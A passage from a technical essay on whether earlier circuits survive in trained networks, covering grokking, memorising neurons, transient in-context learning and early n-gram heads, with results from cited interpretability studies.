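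Memorisation may persist during the plateau in excluded loss. Test loss and the size of the weights both fall steeply during this period, so something is still disappearing. Excluded loss is measured only on the training pairs, so it would miss memorised output that still makes wrong answers more likely on unseen pairs.

Weight decay appears to drive the whole process in these networks. Nanda and colleagues found that in a typical run without weight decay, excluded loss never rose and the network never grokked.

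### The remainder in the finished network

If nothing were left after deleting the key frequencies, the network would give all 113 answers the same probability, and its loss would be ln 113, or about 4.73. Surviving memorisation that still made the right answers more likely would bring the loss below that.

The reported losses are all above chance level. In the main network, Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions that carry the key frequencies from the MLP layer to the logits (a sine and a cosine for each frequency), and the loss rose to 5.27. In four more networks with different random starting weights, deleting the key frequencies from the logits gave losses between 6.5 and 11. The paper does not specify whether these final figures cover only training pairs. Memorised output lowers the loss on training pairs and raises it on others, so an average over both could hide some surviving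 memorisation.

A loss above chance means that the remaining logits are uneven without favouring the right answers. A loss of 5.27 requires little unevenness, since random variation in the logits with a standard deviation of about 1 would raise the loss roughly half a point above chance.

The opposite ablation, which keeps the key frequencies and deletes everything else, is a better guide to what the remainder does. It lowered the main network's loss by 70 per cent, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸, and the loss of the other four networks fell by similar proportions. The remainder therefore makes the finished network slightly worse. Its effect on the loss is equivalent to reducing the right answer's lead by about 1.2 logits, but the network still gives the right answer a probability above 99.9999 per cent.

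The later solution does not reuse whatever is left after cleanup. This residue is unlikely to consist of idle memorising weights, because unopposed weight decay would have erased them over the following 26,000 epochs. It is probably either a by-product of the general algorithm or memorisation that the training data still slightly reinforces.

The embedding matrix contains a different kind of candidate vestige, a sizeable component at a sixth frequency that the later parts of the network hardly use. Only earlier checkpoints could show whether this component is left over from an earlier version of the general algorithm or is a spandrel.

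#### Grokking with dropout

Dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step, can also produce grokking. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, all three runs with a dropout rate of 20 per cent grokked, as did all three at 50 per cent. The networks' embedding matrices were spread much more evenly across frequencies than those of networks trained with weight decay. The Gini coefficient, which is higher when a few frequencies account for most of a matrix, was between 0.19 and 0.26 with dropout, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 in one-layer networks that learned the same task with weight decay and various amounts of data.

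Two of the networks trained with 50 per cent dropout had untidy weights but a test loss below 10⁻⁸, so near-perfect generalisation doesn't require tidy weights. The extra material in the weights might include old memorisation. But it might also include the random starting weights, which would look just as untidy and which nothing steadily shrinks without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the dropout networks needed more training, and that dropout favours redundancy.

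### Replication with permutations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, repeated the analysis on a harder task that uses S5, the group of all 120 ways to reorder five objects. Given two reorderings, the network has to output the single reordering equivalent to performing both in sequence. They trained their main network, which had one hidden layer of 128 neurons, on 40 per cent of the 14,400 possible pairs.

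The general algorithm assigns each reordering a matrix, multiplies the matrices of the two inputs, and compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer. Addition modulo 113 is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. A suitable set of matrices is called a representation, and the main S5 network used two. The "sign" representation assigns +1 to a reordering that takes an even number of swaps and −1 to one that takes an odd number. The "standard" representation uses 4-by-4 matrices. For this task, excluded loss is measured after removing the two representations instead of the key frequencies.

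| Phase | Epochs, modular addition | Epochs, S5 | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | 0–2,000 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | 2,200–87,000 | Rises | Starts to fall | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | 87,000–120,000 | Level in modular addition, still rising in S5 | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The events occur in the same order, which makes it less likely that the phases are peculiar to modular addition. But the plateau in excluded loss did not recur, so it isn't a general sign of cleanup.

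Cleanup on S5 also took far longer than weight decay alone would have needed. The learning rate and weight decay were the same as in modular addition, so a weight that the data did not support would have halved more than 47 times in that time. The training data were probably still supporting much of the memorising solution for most of that period.

In a run with another random seed, test loss fell, levelled off while the network learned a further representation around epoch 100,000, and then fell again. Chughtai and colleagues interpret the second fall as a continuation of cleanup, which would mean that a good deal of memorisation remained after the first.

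#### Where the S5 remainder comes from

Deleting both representations from the main network's logits raised the loss to 7.60, well above the chance level of about 4.79 for 120 answers. A separate ablation kept only the 6 per cent of the output matrix that the two representations don't account for, and gave a loss of 4.80, almost exactly chance.

The part of the output matrix outside the algorithm carries no useful answers and hardly any noise, so the uneven logits behind the 7.60 must pass through the same output directions as the algorithm. That makes a by-product more likely than a separate memorising pathway, although memorised answers could in principle use those directions too.

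There is also no sign of a separate group of memorising neurons. Chughtai and colleagues assigned 119 of the 128 neurons to the standard representation and 7 to the sign representation. The other two were always off. About 12 per cent of the variation in the "standard" neurons did not fit the algorithm, and deleting it left performance unaffected. Chughtai and colleagues suspect that this variation arises because a single layer of ReLU units can only multiply matrices approximately.

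Some excluded losses are too large to be good evidence about memorisation. For transformers trained on S6, the 720 reorderings of six objects, the average was 292, against a chance level of about 6.6. A loss of 292 requires very high confidence in wrong answers. The most likely cause is the ablation itself, which removes the correct signal but leaves by-products that are normally harmless when that signal is present. Excluded loss is useful for tracking the decline of memorisation during training, but its final value is a poor measure of how much remains.

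#### An early component that stays in use

The sign representation is a clearer example of something learned early that survives. The main S5 network learned it around epoch 250, during the memorisation phase, and learned the standard representation only around epoch 50,000. Sign alone cannot solve the task because it only narrows the 120 possible answers to 60. But the finished network still uses it, because deleting it from the logits raises the loss about 250-fold, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁴.

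A network with few neurons can lose an early component that still works. When Chughtai and colleagues trained networks with smaller hidden layers, some dropped the sign representation late in training, after they had generalised, and learned a larger one that generalised better.

### Neurons that memorise wrong labels

Networks that have to keep memorising do contain separate memorising neurons. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 97 with some of the training labels randomised. In their standard example, half of the 9,409 pairs were training data, and 35 per cent of those had random labels. The addition rule gives the wrong output for nearly all the pairs with random labels, so a network can fit them only by memorising them.

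The network had 500 hidden neurons and squared each neuron's input instead of applying ReLU. Without weight decay or any other regularisation, it learned the rule, reaching nearly 100 per cent accuracy on the test set, and also fitted nearly all the training labels, including the corrupted ones.

To separate the neurons responsible, Doshi and colleagues measured how periodic each neuron's weights were. They took the Fourier transform of each weight vector and computed its inverse participation ratio:

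IPR = Σ|u|⁴ / (Σ|u|²)²

The sums run over the Fourier components u. The ratio is 1 if only one component is nonzero and 1/97 if all 97 have equal magnitude. A neuron's score is the average over its three weight vectors, two for the inputs and one for the output. Neurons that contribute to the general algorithm should score high, because the algorithm is periodic.

The scores formed two distinct groups, and pruning confirmed what each group did. When the researchers removed neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest scores, accuracy on the corrupted pairs fell steadily, while accuracy on the test set and the correctly labelled training pairs stayed high. Starting with the highest scores instead reduced test accuracy and left accuracy on the corrupted pairs largely intact. This is stronger evidence than excluded loss because it identifies particular neurons and shows that removing each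 group causes a different kind of damage.

The network still needs these memorising neurons to fit the corrupted pairs, so they are not vestiges. With clean labels, the general algorithm eventually gets every training pair right, and fitting the data no longer requires them. The experiment is most useful as a benchmark because it shows what surviving memorisation looks like when it is certainly present.

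A broadly similar division appears on sparse parity, where a network must decide whether a few particular bits in a longer string contain an odd number of 1s. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023), by William Merrill and co-authors, describes grokking on this task as a competition between a sparse subnetwork (a few of the network's units) and a dense one. According to Varma and colleagues' summary, the sparse subnetwork grows during grokking and produces the outputs that generalise. This growth alone doesn't show whether the dense subnetwork shrinks away or is merely outweighed.

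#### What weight decay changes

Weight decay removed memorisation even though memorisation still helped the network fit corrupted training labels. With a coefficient of 5, the network in Doshi and colleagues' standard example memorised only some of the corrupted pairs. With a coefficient of 15, it memorised almost none and gave the true sums for the corrupted pairs instead of the labels it had trained on. Its training accuracy ended near 65 per cent and its test accuracy at 100 per cent.

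The networks with regularisation first memorised the corrupted labels, reaching high accuracy on both training and test data. Later, their training accuracy dropped abruptly to about the share of correct labels. On clean data, cleanup (the removal of memorised answers) leaves training accuracy unchanged. Label noise makes cleanup visible because the network loses accuracy on the corrupted pairs.

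Almost no low-scoring neurons remained at a weight decay coefficient of 15. Doshi and colleagues conclude that weight decay converts memorising neurons into generalising ones, which would mean that the new function overwrites the old. However, their histograms compare separate finished networks and do not follow individual neurons during training. The decay was also so strong that, at their learning rate of 0.01, a weight with no gradient opposing the decay would lose half its size in four or five steps, so hardly any dormant structure could survive.

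Batch normalisation led to a different outcome. It rescales each neuron's output to a standard range over a batch of examples, then multiplies it by a learned factor. In a network with batch normalisation that ignored the corrupted labels, the low-scoring neurons remained, but their learned factors were smaller than those of the high-scoring neurons, so they had less influence on the output.

This is the closest thing in these experiments to a dormant vestige, with weights largely in place but little effect. It is not proof, because a low score only means that a neuron's weights are not periodic, and random weights that never memorised anything would also score low. Raising the factors again would test this directly. If the network produced the corrupted labels again, the neurons had kept the old solution. The effect may also be specific to this design. In one-layer transformers and three-layer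 ReLU networks, batch normalisation only helped the rule and the memorised exceptions to coexist, and weight decay was essential for ignoring corrupted labels.

### Returning to memorisation

A grokked network can return to memorising if it continues training on too few examples. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs for addition modulo 113, then continued training on subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs. With the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell from 100 per cent to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. The same effect occurred on nine other tasks to varying degrees.

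Accuracy changed sharply around a critical amount of data, and the strength of weight decay had almost no effect on final accuracy. The efficiency theory predicts both results. Ordinary forgetting usually follows training on new material, but these networks were retrained on only a subset of their original training data.

The experiment can't show that an old memorising circuit survived and became active again, because there may never have been one. The networks started with the full set of pairs, and Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained on 60 per cent of the pairs or more generalise immediately, without a separate memorising stage. The networks could also easily have formed a new memorising circuit. Memorising is fast, as shown by the run that fitted its training data within 200 steps, and a few hundred pairs take less work to memorise than several thousand.

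A better experiment would take a network that had memorised a small training set and then grokked, and train it further on only part of that set. A control network that had generalised from the start would receive the same subset. If the first network returned to memorising faster than the control, that would suggest some of the old circuit was still there. Researchers could also measure how much the weights it then used for memorising overlapped with those it used before grokking. A high overlap would be hard to explain if the circuit had formed from scratch.

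Ungrokking does provide evidence about the general algorithm, which in this case is the mechanism being replaced. Networks that had already generalised kept a test accuracy of about 70 per cent when trained on 800 to 1,000 pairs, while a network starting from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach a similar level. Varma and colleagues also found that, on the same data, a network starting with the general algorithm ended with a lower training loss than one starting from random weights. The earlier solution evidently affected the final network.

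The runs in which the ratio between the two circuits' logits changed smoothly were also ungrokking runs. So some of the general circuit probably remains in networks that have mostly gone back to memorising, although the researchers' method tends to overestimate how much.

### Late collapse

Test accuracy can also collapse after grokking without any change in the data. In Doshi and colleagues' standard example, a network trained with a weight decay coefficient of 20 first learned the rule perfectly and ignored the corrupted labels. Later, its accuracy fell to chance on both the training and the test data.

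The network collapsed because its weights kept shrinking. Because the network squares each neuron's input, the gradient on a first-layer weight is proportional to the product of two other weights. Halving all the weights cuts that product to a quarter but only halves the weight decay. Once the weights fall below a certain size, the gradient is too weak to offset weight decay. In the experiments, this kind of collapse occurred only with activation functions such as squaring and with adaptive optimisers such as AdamW.

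In ungrokking, training accuracy stays at 100 per cent because a memorising solution takes over from the general one. In Doshi and colleagues' network, training accuracy fell along with test accuracy, so this collapse was not a return to memorisation. The network's strong weight decay would have removed any remnant of the memorising solution long before.

Varma and colleagues trained one network on only 1,532 pairs for more than 30 million epochs. Its test accuracy rose to about 55 per cent at epoch 8 million, stayed there for 10 million epochs, and then rose to 100 per cent as the weights suddenly shrank. Around epoch 32 million the test loss rose again, and the researchers say they don't know why. Measuring excluded loss at checkpoints before and after this rise would show whether memorisation was growing again.

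## How transient in-context learning leaves half its circuit in use

In-context learning (ICL), solving a task from examples in the input without any change of weights, can emerge during training and then give way to memorisation. This reverses the order seen in grokking, where a network memorises first and generalises later. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a task that they could solve either from examples in the input or from memory. The networks learned to use the examples, then gradually switched to memory while the training loss kept falling. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the switch in a network small enough to analyse in detail. They found that the second half of the ICL circuit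 stays in use under the new strategy, while the first half changes function.

### A task with two solutions

The 2025 network had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLP layers. It trained on images of handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset. Flips and rotations turned the original 1,623 characters into 12,984 classes, and the researchers trained on 12,800 of them. Each class had 20 drawings and one fixed label.

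A training sequence consists of a drawing and its label, a second drawing and its label, and a final drawing, called the query, whose label the network has to give. One of the first two drawings always shows the same character as the query. The network can therefore find the matching drawing and copy its label, which is in-context learning (ICL), or recall the character's label from its weights. Both methods give the right label on every training sequence, so the researchers needed test sequences on which the two methods give different answers. In the table, the query is always character X, and training has always paired X with label 24, Y with 25 and Z with 26.

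| Sequences | Context | ICL answers | CIWL answers | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X–24, Y–25 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| ICL test | X–0, Y–1 | 0 | A guess | 0 |
| CIWL test | Y–24, Z–26 | A guess | 24 | 24 |
| IWL test | Y–25, Z–26 | A guess | A guess | 24 |
| Flip test | X–25, Y–24 | 25 | 24 | 25 |

Context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) uses pairings stored in the weights but needs the correct label to appear somewhere in the input. Plain in-weights learning (IWL) would work without the context. Accuracy on every test except the IWL test is based only on the two labels in the context, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

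In-context learning (ICL) dominated early in training. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, the network could do both ICL and context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), and its accuracy on the flip test fell from its peak to zero as CIWL took over. By the end it scored 98.7 per cent on the CIWL test. Plain recall, or in-weights learning (IWL), barely developed. Even in a run 16 times as long, accuracy on the IWL test was 0.08 per cent, against 0.008 per cent for guessing among all 12,800 labels. The late strategy therefore still depends on the context, which is unexpected for a network that is supposed to have switched to memory.

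### How the two circuits work

The ICL circuit is the usual pairing of a previous-token head in layer 1 with an induction head in layer 2. In this task, the previous-token head marks each label with the drawing before it, and the induction head copies the label whose drawing matches the query.

At the end of training, the layer-2 heads still attend from the query to a label and copy it. But they now choose the label that was paired with the query's character in training, regardless of which drawing is next to that label. Elhage and colleagues had called this pattern a skip-trigram, in which an earlier token and the current token together predict the next one. To confirm the copying, Singh and colleagues switched off all but one layer-2 head at a time and forced the remaining head to attend more to the correct label or more to the wrong one. The output followed the attention almost perfectly.

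The visible change is in layer 1, whose heads stop attending from each label to the drawing before it and instead attend from the label to itself. The researchers believe that layer 1 now converts each label into something like a typical image of its character. If so, layer 2 makes the same comparison throughout training. It matches the query against what layer 1 has written at each label, which is at first the drawing from the context and later a stored prototype. They could not check the prototype idea directly because the information about each class seems to be spread across the heads in overlapping form.

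### Swapping layers between checkpoints

Attention patterns alone are weak evidence that layer 2 stays the same, since a head can have similar patterns at two checkpoints but produce different outputs. Splicing, which combines weights from two checkpoints of the same run into one network, gives better evidence. The researchers cut the network into a first half (the embedding and layer 1) and a second half (layer 2 and the output matrix).

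They first joined layer 2 from the end of training to layer 1 from each saved checkpoint. For every checkpoint after the initial flat stretch of training, the spliced network behaved like the original network at that checkpoint. The final layer 2 performed ICL when joined to a layer 1 from the period when ICL dominated, and CIWL when joined to a later one.

They then did the reverse, freezing the first half at one checkpoint and advancing the second half through later ones. Behaviour stopped changing once the first half was frozen. The whole transition from ICL to CIWL thus depends on changes in the embedding and layer 1, and other changes to layer 2 made little difference on these tests.

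Layer 2 is a reused vestige by the standard set out at the start, because it served the earlier strategy, the flip test shows that behaviour moved to another, and the later strategy needs it. The splices also show, as ablation could not, that layer 2 can still do its old job. Even in a finished network that scores zero on the flip test, the second layer will do ICL when given a suitable first layer. In a variant with MLP layers and only five drawings per class, ICL faded and then came back. Nobody has spliced that run, but a surviving layer 2 would make a return easier because only layer 1 would have to change.

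Layer 1, by contrast, lost its old attention pattern after the peak of ICL in the main run. Three of its eight heads had supplied most of the previous-token attention, and switching them off at checkpoints near the peak reduced ICL to chance, so ICL depended on them at that time. The researchers used Adam, an optimiser related to AdamW, and their paper mentions no weight decay, so decay probably did not remove the pattern. Without decay, idle weights would have stayed where they were, so gradients from the training data must have rewritten the pattern. Whether any of the old weights are still recognisable is unknown, since a change in attention doesn't show how far the weights behind it moved.

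### Is the dependence on layer 1 inherited?

Layer 1 has little direct effect on the output. When Singh and colleagues cut its direct path, accuracy on the CIWL test fell from 98.7 to 98.5 per cent. Layer 1 acts mainly through layer 2, where every head computes queries, keys and values from the residual stream. The match between queries and keys determines where the head attends, and the values hold the content it copies. The researchers removed layer 1's contribution to each of the three separately.

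| Layer 1's contribution removed from | Accuracy on the CIWL test |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7% |
| Layer 2's queries | 95.4% |
| Layer 2's values | 59.3% |
| Layer 2's keys | 57.5% |

Without layer 1's contribution to the keys or the values, the network performs little better than chance. This is odd, because CIWL doesn't need two layers. A one-layer network trained on the same data learned it just as well, and never showed any ICL. Induction circuits do need layer 1, particularly for the keys, so the CIWL circuit may have its two-layer form because it grew out of an induction circuit.

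That conclusion needs a comparison with two-layer networks that never had ICL. The researchers trained one such network on the ordinary data while preventing layer 1 from attending to the previous token. CIWL developed along nearly the same curve as before and ICL did not appear, so ICL is not a necessary step towards CIWL. But the paper doesn't report removing keys, values or queries in this network, or in the runs described below that trained on CIWL sequences alone, so we can't tell whether the dependence on layer 1 is inherited.

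A plausible alternative is that gradient descent, which adjusts both layers from the first step, may well spread a two-layer network's work over both even when one would be enough. Layer 2 then adapts to layer 1's output, so cutting the connection causes damage whatever the network's history. This is a milder form of the problem Saphra raised about ablation. If the blocked network lost as much accuracy as the standard one, the spread of work would be the better explanation. A much smaller loss would point to inheritance.

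### Training with a borrowed second layer

The next experiments concern why ICL appears at all, given that the network ends up using a different strategy. Singh and colleagues trained networks on sequences that only ICL can solve, reshuffling the pairing of characters and labels for each sequence. The loss plateaued for a long time, and the networks learned much more slowly than on the ordinary data, although ICL might be expected to form more readily when nothing else works.

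The researchers then repeated the training with the second half of the network fixed from the start, using weights from the end of a standard run, when the network was using CIWL. They trained only the embedding and layer 1, and ICL now formed quickly. An induction circuit is slow to learn because both halves have to be right before either is of much use, so supplying one half removes most of the delay.

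On the ordinary data, CIWL may supply that half, because it partly trains layer 2 as it slowly grows, and ICL can use the result. But the borrowed weights came from a run that had passed through ICL, so they could have helped simply because they had once been part of an induction circuit.

To rule this out, the researchers trained another network only on sequences that CIWL can solve and ICL cannot. They copied its second half from various checkpoints and trained the rest on ICL-only data. ICL formed only when the copied weights came from checkpoints between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences. Layer 2 can therefore become suitable for ICL without having taken part in it. This is also slight evidence against inheritance in the previous question, because an induction circuit works only if layer 2 can use what layer 1 writes.

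Layer 2 still supports ICL at the end of a standard run, but not late in a CIWL-only run. At first glance, this difference looks like a lasting trace of ICL in the standard network, which the CIWL-only network lacks because it never learned ICL.

But the two networks also differ in their data. In the standard run, every sequence throughout training shows the query's character next to its correct label, so layer 2 can keep its ability to compare the query with a drawing without hurting performance. In the CIWL-only run, the drawings beside the labels are useless, and training can specialise layer 2 in ways that make it unusable for ICL. Singh and colleagues attribute the late failure to such specialisation. The difference between the networks might therefore come entirely from what continued to reduce the loss on their data.

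The network with blocked previous-token attention can separate the two explanations because it trained on the standard data but never had ICL. If its final layer 2 speeds up ICL as much as the standard network's does, the data explain the difference. If it helps less, the standard network has retained something from when it had ICL.

### Cooperation and competition

Singh and colleagues call the relation between the two strategies "coopetition", a term from business and game theory for cooperation between rivals. The strategies share layer 2 and compete over layer 1. In their account, a strategy that is later replaced can still appear if it lowers the loss, lies close to the path towards the final strategy, and develops faster than that strategy.

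Speed matters because ICL does not emerge once the CIWL circuit has fully formed. When the researchers moved networks from CIWL-only data to the ordinary data, those from early checkpoints used ICL for a time, but those from later checkpoints kept using CIWL. ICL also never appeared on a dataset of 1,600 classes with five drawings each, probably because the network learned those pairings too quickly.

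They also ruled out the idea that ICL appears because the random starting weights happen to contain most of an induction circuit. They retrained the main network from the same starting weights with the three important layer-1 heads switched off throughout, and ICL still appeared, slightly later and using other heads. Training therefore seems to push the network steadily towards ICL.

#### A toy model with shared factors

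To capture these dynamics, the researchers wrote down a loss function for four vectors, a, b, c and d, each with a target value marked by a star:

Loss = (E_ICL + μ) × E_CIWL + α‖a‖²‖d‖²

E_ICL = ‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖²

E_CIWL = ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖²

The operation ⊗ multiplies every combination of entries, taking one from each vector, so an error reaches zero only when all three of its vectors are right. The vectors b and c stand for the shared layer 2, a for the previous-token version of layer 1, and d for the version in which each token attends to itself. Because the loss multiplies the two errors, either strategy can remove most of it. The constant μ makes ICL slightly worse than CIWL in the long run, and the last term, with strength α, penalises having a and d at the same time. The simulations set both μ and α to 0.1. They used 20 entries each for a, b and c but 160 for d, which makes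 d slower to learn.

In a typical simulation, a, b and c approach their targets first. The first bracket then falls to μ, which leaves 0.1 × E_CIWL in the loss, so training keeps improving d. If μ were zero, the E_CIWL term would vanish once ICL was complete, and the last term would push d to zero instead.

With μ at 0.1, d eventually reaches its target and E_CIWL drops to zero. The product is then zero whatever the value of a, so only the penalty acts on a. The penalty's gradient is 2α‖d‖²·a (up to a rescaling for vector size), so a shrinks exponentially. This is the same curve as free decay under AdamW, except that the rate depends on the size of d, the rival component, rather than on a weight-decay coefficient. The model loses a, one part of the old circuit, but still fully uses the other two, the shared vectors b and c, because the winning strategy depends on them.

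The competition between a and d is an assumption of the model, though, so the model can't explain it. Competition makes sense within a single head, because the attention weights at each position sum to one, and more attention to the label itself leaves less for the drawing. But layer 1 has eight heads, and some could have kept attending to the previous token while the others did the new job. It is still unclear why this doesn't happen.

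The model passed one real test. It predicts that ICL will persist if it is faster to learn and just as good in the end. In the standard data, ICL has to match two different drawings of the same character, which is harder than matching the query to a fixed label. The researchers therefore changed the data so that the matching drawing in the context was identical to the query. ICL then became permanent in the small network. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer network with MLP layers, although fading is so slow at that size that ICL had not fully disappeared even with the standard data.

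In a smaller success for the toy model, the researchers noticed that its CIWL briefly worsened just as ICL neared completion, then found the same effect in the transformer's loss curve. However, some of the toy simulations never left their initial plateau.

### The dispute over regularisation

Regularisation refers to training rules, such as weight decay, that penalise large weights. The experiments gave conflicting results on whether it makes ICL last or fade.

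The 2023 study trained 12-layer transformers on longer sequences, with eight labelled drawings before the query. ICL faded without any regularisation. Adding a penalty on the squared weights slowed the fading and then seemed to stop it, at least over the training lengths tried, and in-weights learning faded instead. With penalties above 0.0001, ICL faded again, but these networks also did poorly on the in-weights test. Singh and colleagues concluded that the ICL circuit needs a smaller weight norm than the in-weights circuit. Under the efficiency theory, ICL would be the more efficient circuit, and its loss would be grokking in reverse.

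Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, found almost the opposite in a network with one attention layer followed by a three-layer MLP. The network had to give one of two labels for an item that appeared among 100 labelled items. ICL faded only if they regularised the attention head more heavily than the MLP.

Their theory treats the two circuits as independent. The attention head does ICL, the MLP recalls stored labels, and the network adds their logits. Once ICL has formed, the loss is approximately

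C·e^(−w) + λw²/2

where w is what the head adds to the correct label's logit and λ is the penalty on w. C measures how much the MLP still has to memorise, starting near 1 and falling towards 0. Setting the slope to zero gives w·e^w = C/λ. With λ = 0.001, w settles at about 5.2 when C is 1, at 1.7 when C is 0.01, and at only 0.09 when C is 0.0001. On an unfamiliar item the MLP's output is arbitrary, and a contribution of 0.09 from the head will rarely decide the answer. With no penalty, w never stops growing, so ICL doesn't fade.

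In this account the old circuit decays as a whole. That makes sense for this network, because the MLP can recall a label from the query item alone, without the attention head. Nguyen and Reddy also used the assumption of independence to derive a relation between the loss on ICL sequences and the loss on in-weights sequences, and their transformer's losses matched it closely. The assumption would fail in the two-layer attention-only network, where both strategies use the same heads.

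Looking at which weights the penalty affects resolves part of the disagreement. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that a single penalty on the whole network affects different circuits in ways that are hard to separate, and that this might explain the "puzzling" result of 2023. An experiment in the 2023 paper supports them. ICL still faded when weight decay was applied only to the attention layers, but it faded less when decay was applied only to the MLP layers or only to the network that processes the images. Both groups thus agree that penalising the memorising parts protects ICL.

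That leaves the case without regularisation, where ICL faded in 2023 but persisted in Nguyen and Reddy's network. The data may explain the difference. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, the context always contains an exact copy of the query item, and the 2025 experiments found that ICL lasts under this condition. If the context contains only a different drawing of the same character, ICL is the slightly worse strategy, and training on that data is enough to remove it. An exact copy removes most of that pressure, so ICL fades only if something else, such as a penalty on the attention head, drives it out.

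The results of Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) in *Softmax > Linear* also fit this reading. Their architecture was much like Nguyen and Reddy's, with one attention layer and an MLP. The network had to classify a new point on a sphere from 30 labelled points, none of which was a copy of it. They trained with Adam and mention no weight decay. ICL appeared and then faded when the training data used 4, 8 or 16 ways of assigning labels to regions of the sphere. It lasted when there were hundreds, and with only two the network seemed to go straight to memorizing.

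The question remains open because the studies also differ in their optimisers and tasks. Nguyen and Reddy, for instance, used plain stochastic gradient descent. One test would be to train their network without regularisation on noisy copies of the query item. If ICL fades, the data were responsible.

The attention weights in Dragutinović and colleagues' network contrast with the two-layer case. At the peak of ICL, they resembled the weights that theory prescribes for an ICL algorithm, but by the end of training they had changed and no longer seemed to implement it. Something may still be left for the MLP to use, but the researchers did no splicing, so there is no clear sign that half of the circuit survived in this network.

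### Fading without induction heads

Induction heads can't explain every case of transience. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports it in a one-layer transformer that never forms them. ICL also doesn't always come first. According to *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025), networks trained on Omniglot characters moved from ICL to in-weights learning, but networks trained to predict values of a sine curve moved in the opposite direction. In the second case, any vestige would come from the memorised solution. This comparison is based on behaviour, so it doesn't show what happened to the components.

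Turnbull and Simon (2026) propose the most radical alternative in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*. They studied kernel regression, a method that combines fixed features and has no circuits to form or lose. Each input contained a few points from a linear function, and the task was to predict the function's value at another point. The training data included a limited number of these functions, 16 in their main example.

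As the number of training examples grew, the kernel model first learned the average of the training functions, then came close to a general method that also worked for new functions, and finally memorised the training functions and did worse on new ones. The general solution is roughly the memorising solution without its more complex terms. The model learns the simple terms first, so it generalises for a while before the complex terms pull its answers towards the nearest training function.

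On this account, the early solution never falls out of use. All its terms remain, and training adds more, so a search for vestiges would find only working parts of the final solution.

Turnbull and Simon have some evidence that this applies to transformers. Their theory predicts which statistics of the training functions drive memorisation, and removing those statistics substantially delayed memorisation in transformers, even with the same number of training functions. But the Omniglot network didn't only add terms, since that would have preserved its first layer's old behaviour. Its previous-token attention disappeared, and putting back an old first half restored ICL.

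## Early n-gram heads in a small language model

Early in training, language models predict the next word much as a table of short word sequences would. This n-gram phase occurs in ordinary training on text, whereas the transient in-context learning on Omniglot characters depended on a specially built dataset. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) tracks all sixteen attention heads of a small language model through this phase to the end of training. Many of the heads that first predicted common sequences later served other functions, which makes them reused vestiges, though there is weaker evidence for what they lost than for what they gained.

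### The n-gram phase across models

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared 1,418 model checkpoints with n-gram models. Most checkpoints came from transformers with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and the rest came from small Mamba (state-space) and RWKV (recurrent) models. At each checkpoint, the researchers correlated the log-probabilities that the model assigned to words in unfamiliar sentences with those from n-gram models built from the training data.

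In every model, the correlation peaked first for single words and last for 5-grams, the same sequence that Tyler Chang and co-authors had found in small transformers. After peaking, the correlations with the shorter n-grams fell, and the drop was greater in larger models. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* had reported the start of this sequence in 2021, with models that came closest to the bigram distribution early in training and then moved away from it.

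A model's correlation with bigram log-probabilities can fall even if the model keeps its bigram mechanism. Suppose its scores at first match the bigram log-probabilities exactly, and training then adds an uncorrelated contribution that varies just as much from word to word. The correlation drops from 1 to about 0.71, although the bigram part hasn't changed. Larger models may move further from short n-grams simply because they add more of these other contributions.

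Behavioural evidence suggests that some of the early statistics remain. Michaelov and colleagues predicted each model's log-probabilities from word frequency, 5-gram probability and the word's similarity in meaning to its context. Late in training, frequency still had a positive effect after they accounted for the other two, so the models gave common words more probability than the 5-gram statistics would suggest. This could be a trace of the earliest phase, but it could also be good prediction, because counts of five-word sequences are often too sparse to rely on and even an ideal predictor would then use frequency.

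*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tested Pythia checkpoints on artificial text that followed only bigram statistics. After training step 8,000, the 12-billion-parameter model began to predict this text better as the preceding context grew longer. Each sample had 2,049 tokens, too few for most pairs to recur, so the model was probably using bigram statistics still stored in its weights. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) supports this by locating sets of weights that produce bigram predictions long after the full model's predictions have moved beyond bigrams.

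None of this identifies what happened to particular components, for which researchers have to follow the components themselves.

### A model small enough to follow

Wang and colleagues' model has two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. It has about 3 million parameters and a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens, and it trained for about 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large text dataset. Each head's label gives its layer and position, counting from zero, so 0:7 is the last head in the first layer and 1:0 is the first head in the second.

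The head-by-head analysis builds on *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), which divided the same training run into five stages:

1. The model learns bigrams.
2. It learns multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens, with or without gaps. Most of those in this study are three or four tokens long, and "prevent … from" is an example.
3. Previous-token heads develop, between about step 6,500 and step 8,500.
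4. Induction heads develop.
5. The model converges.

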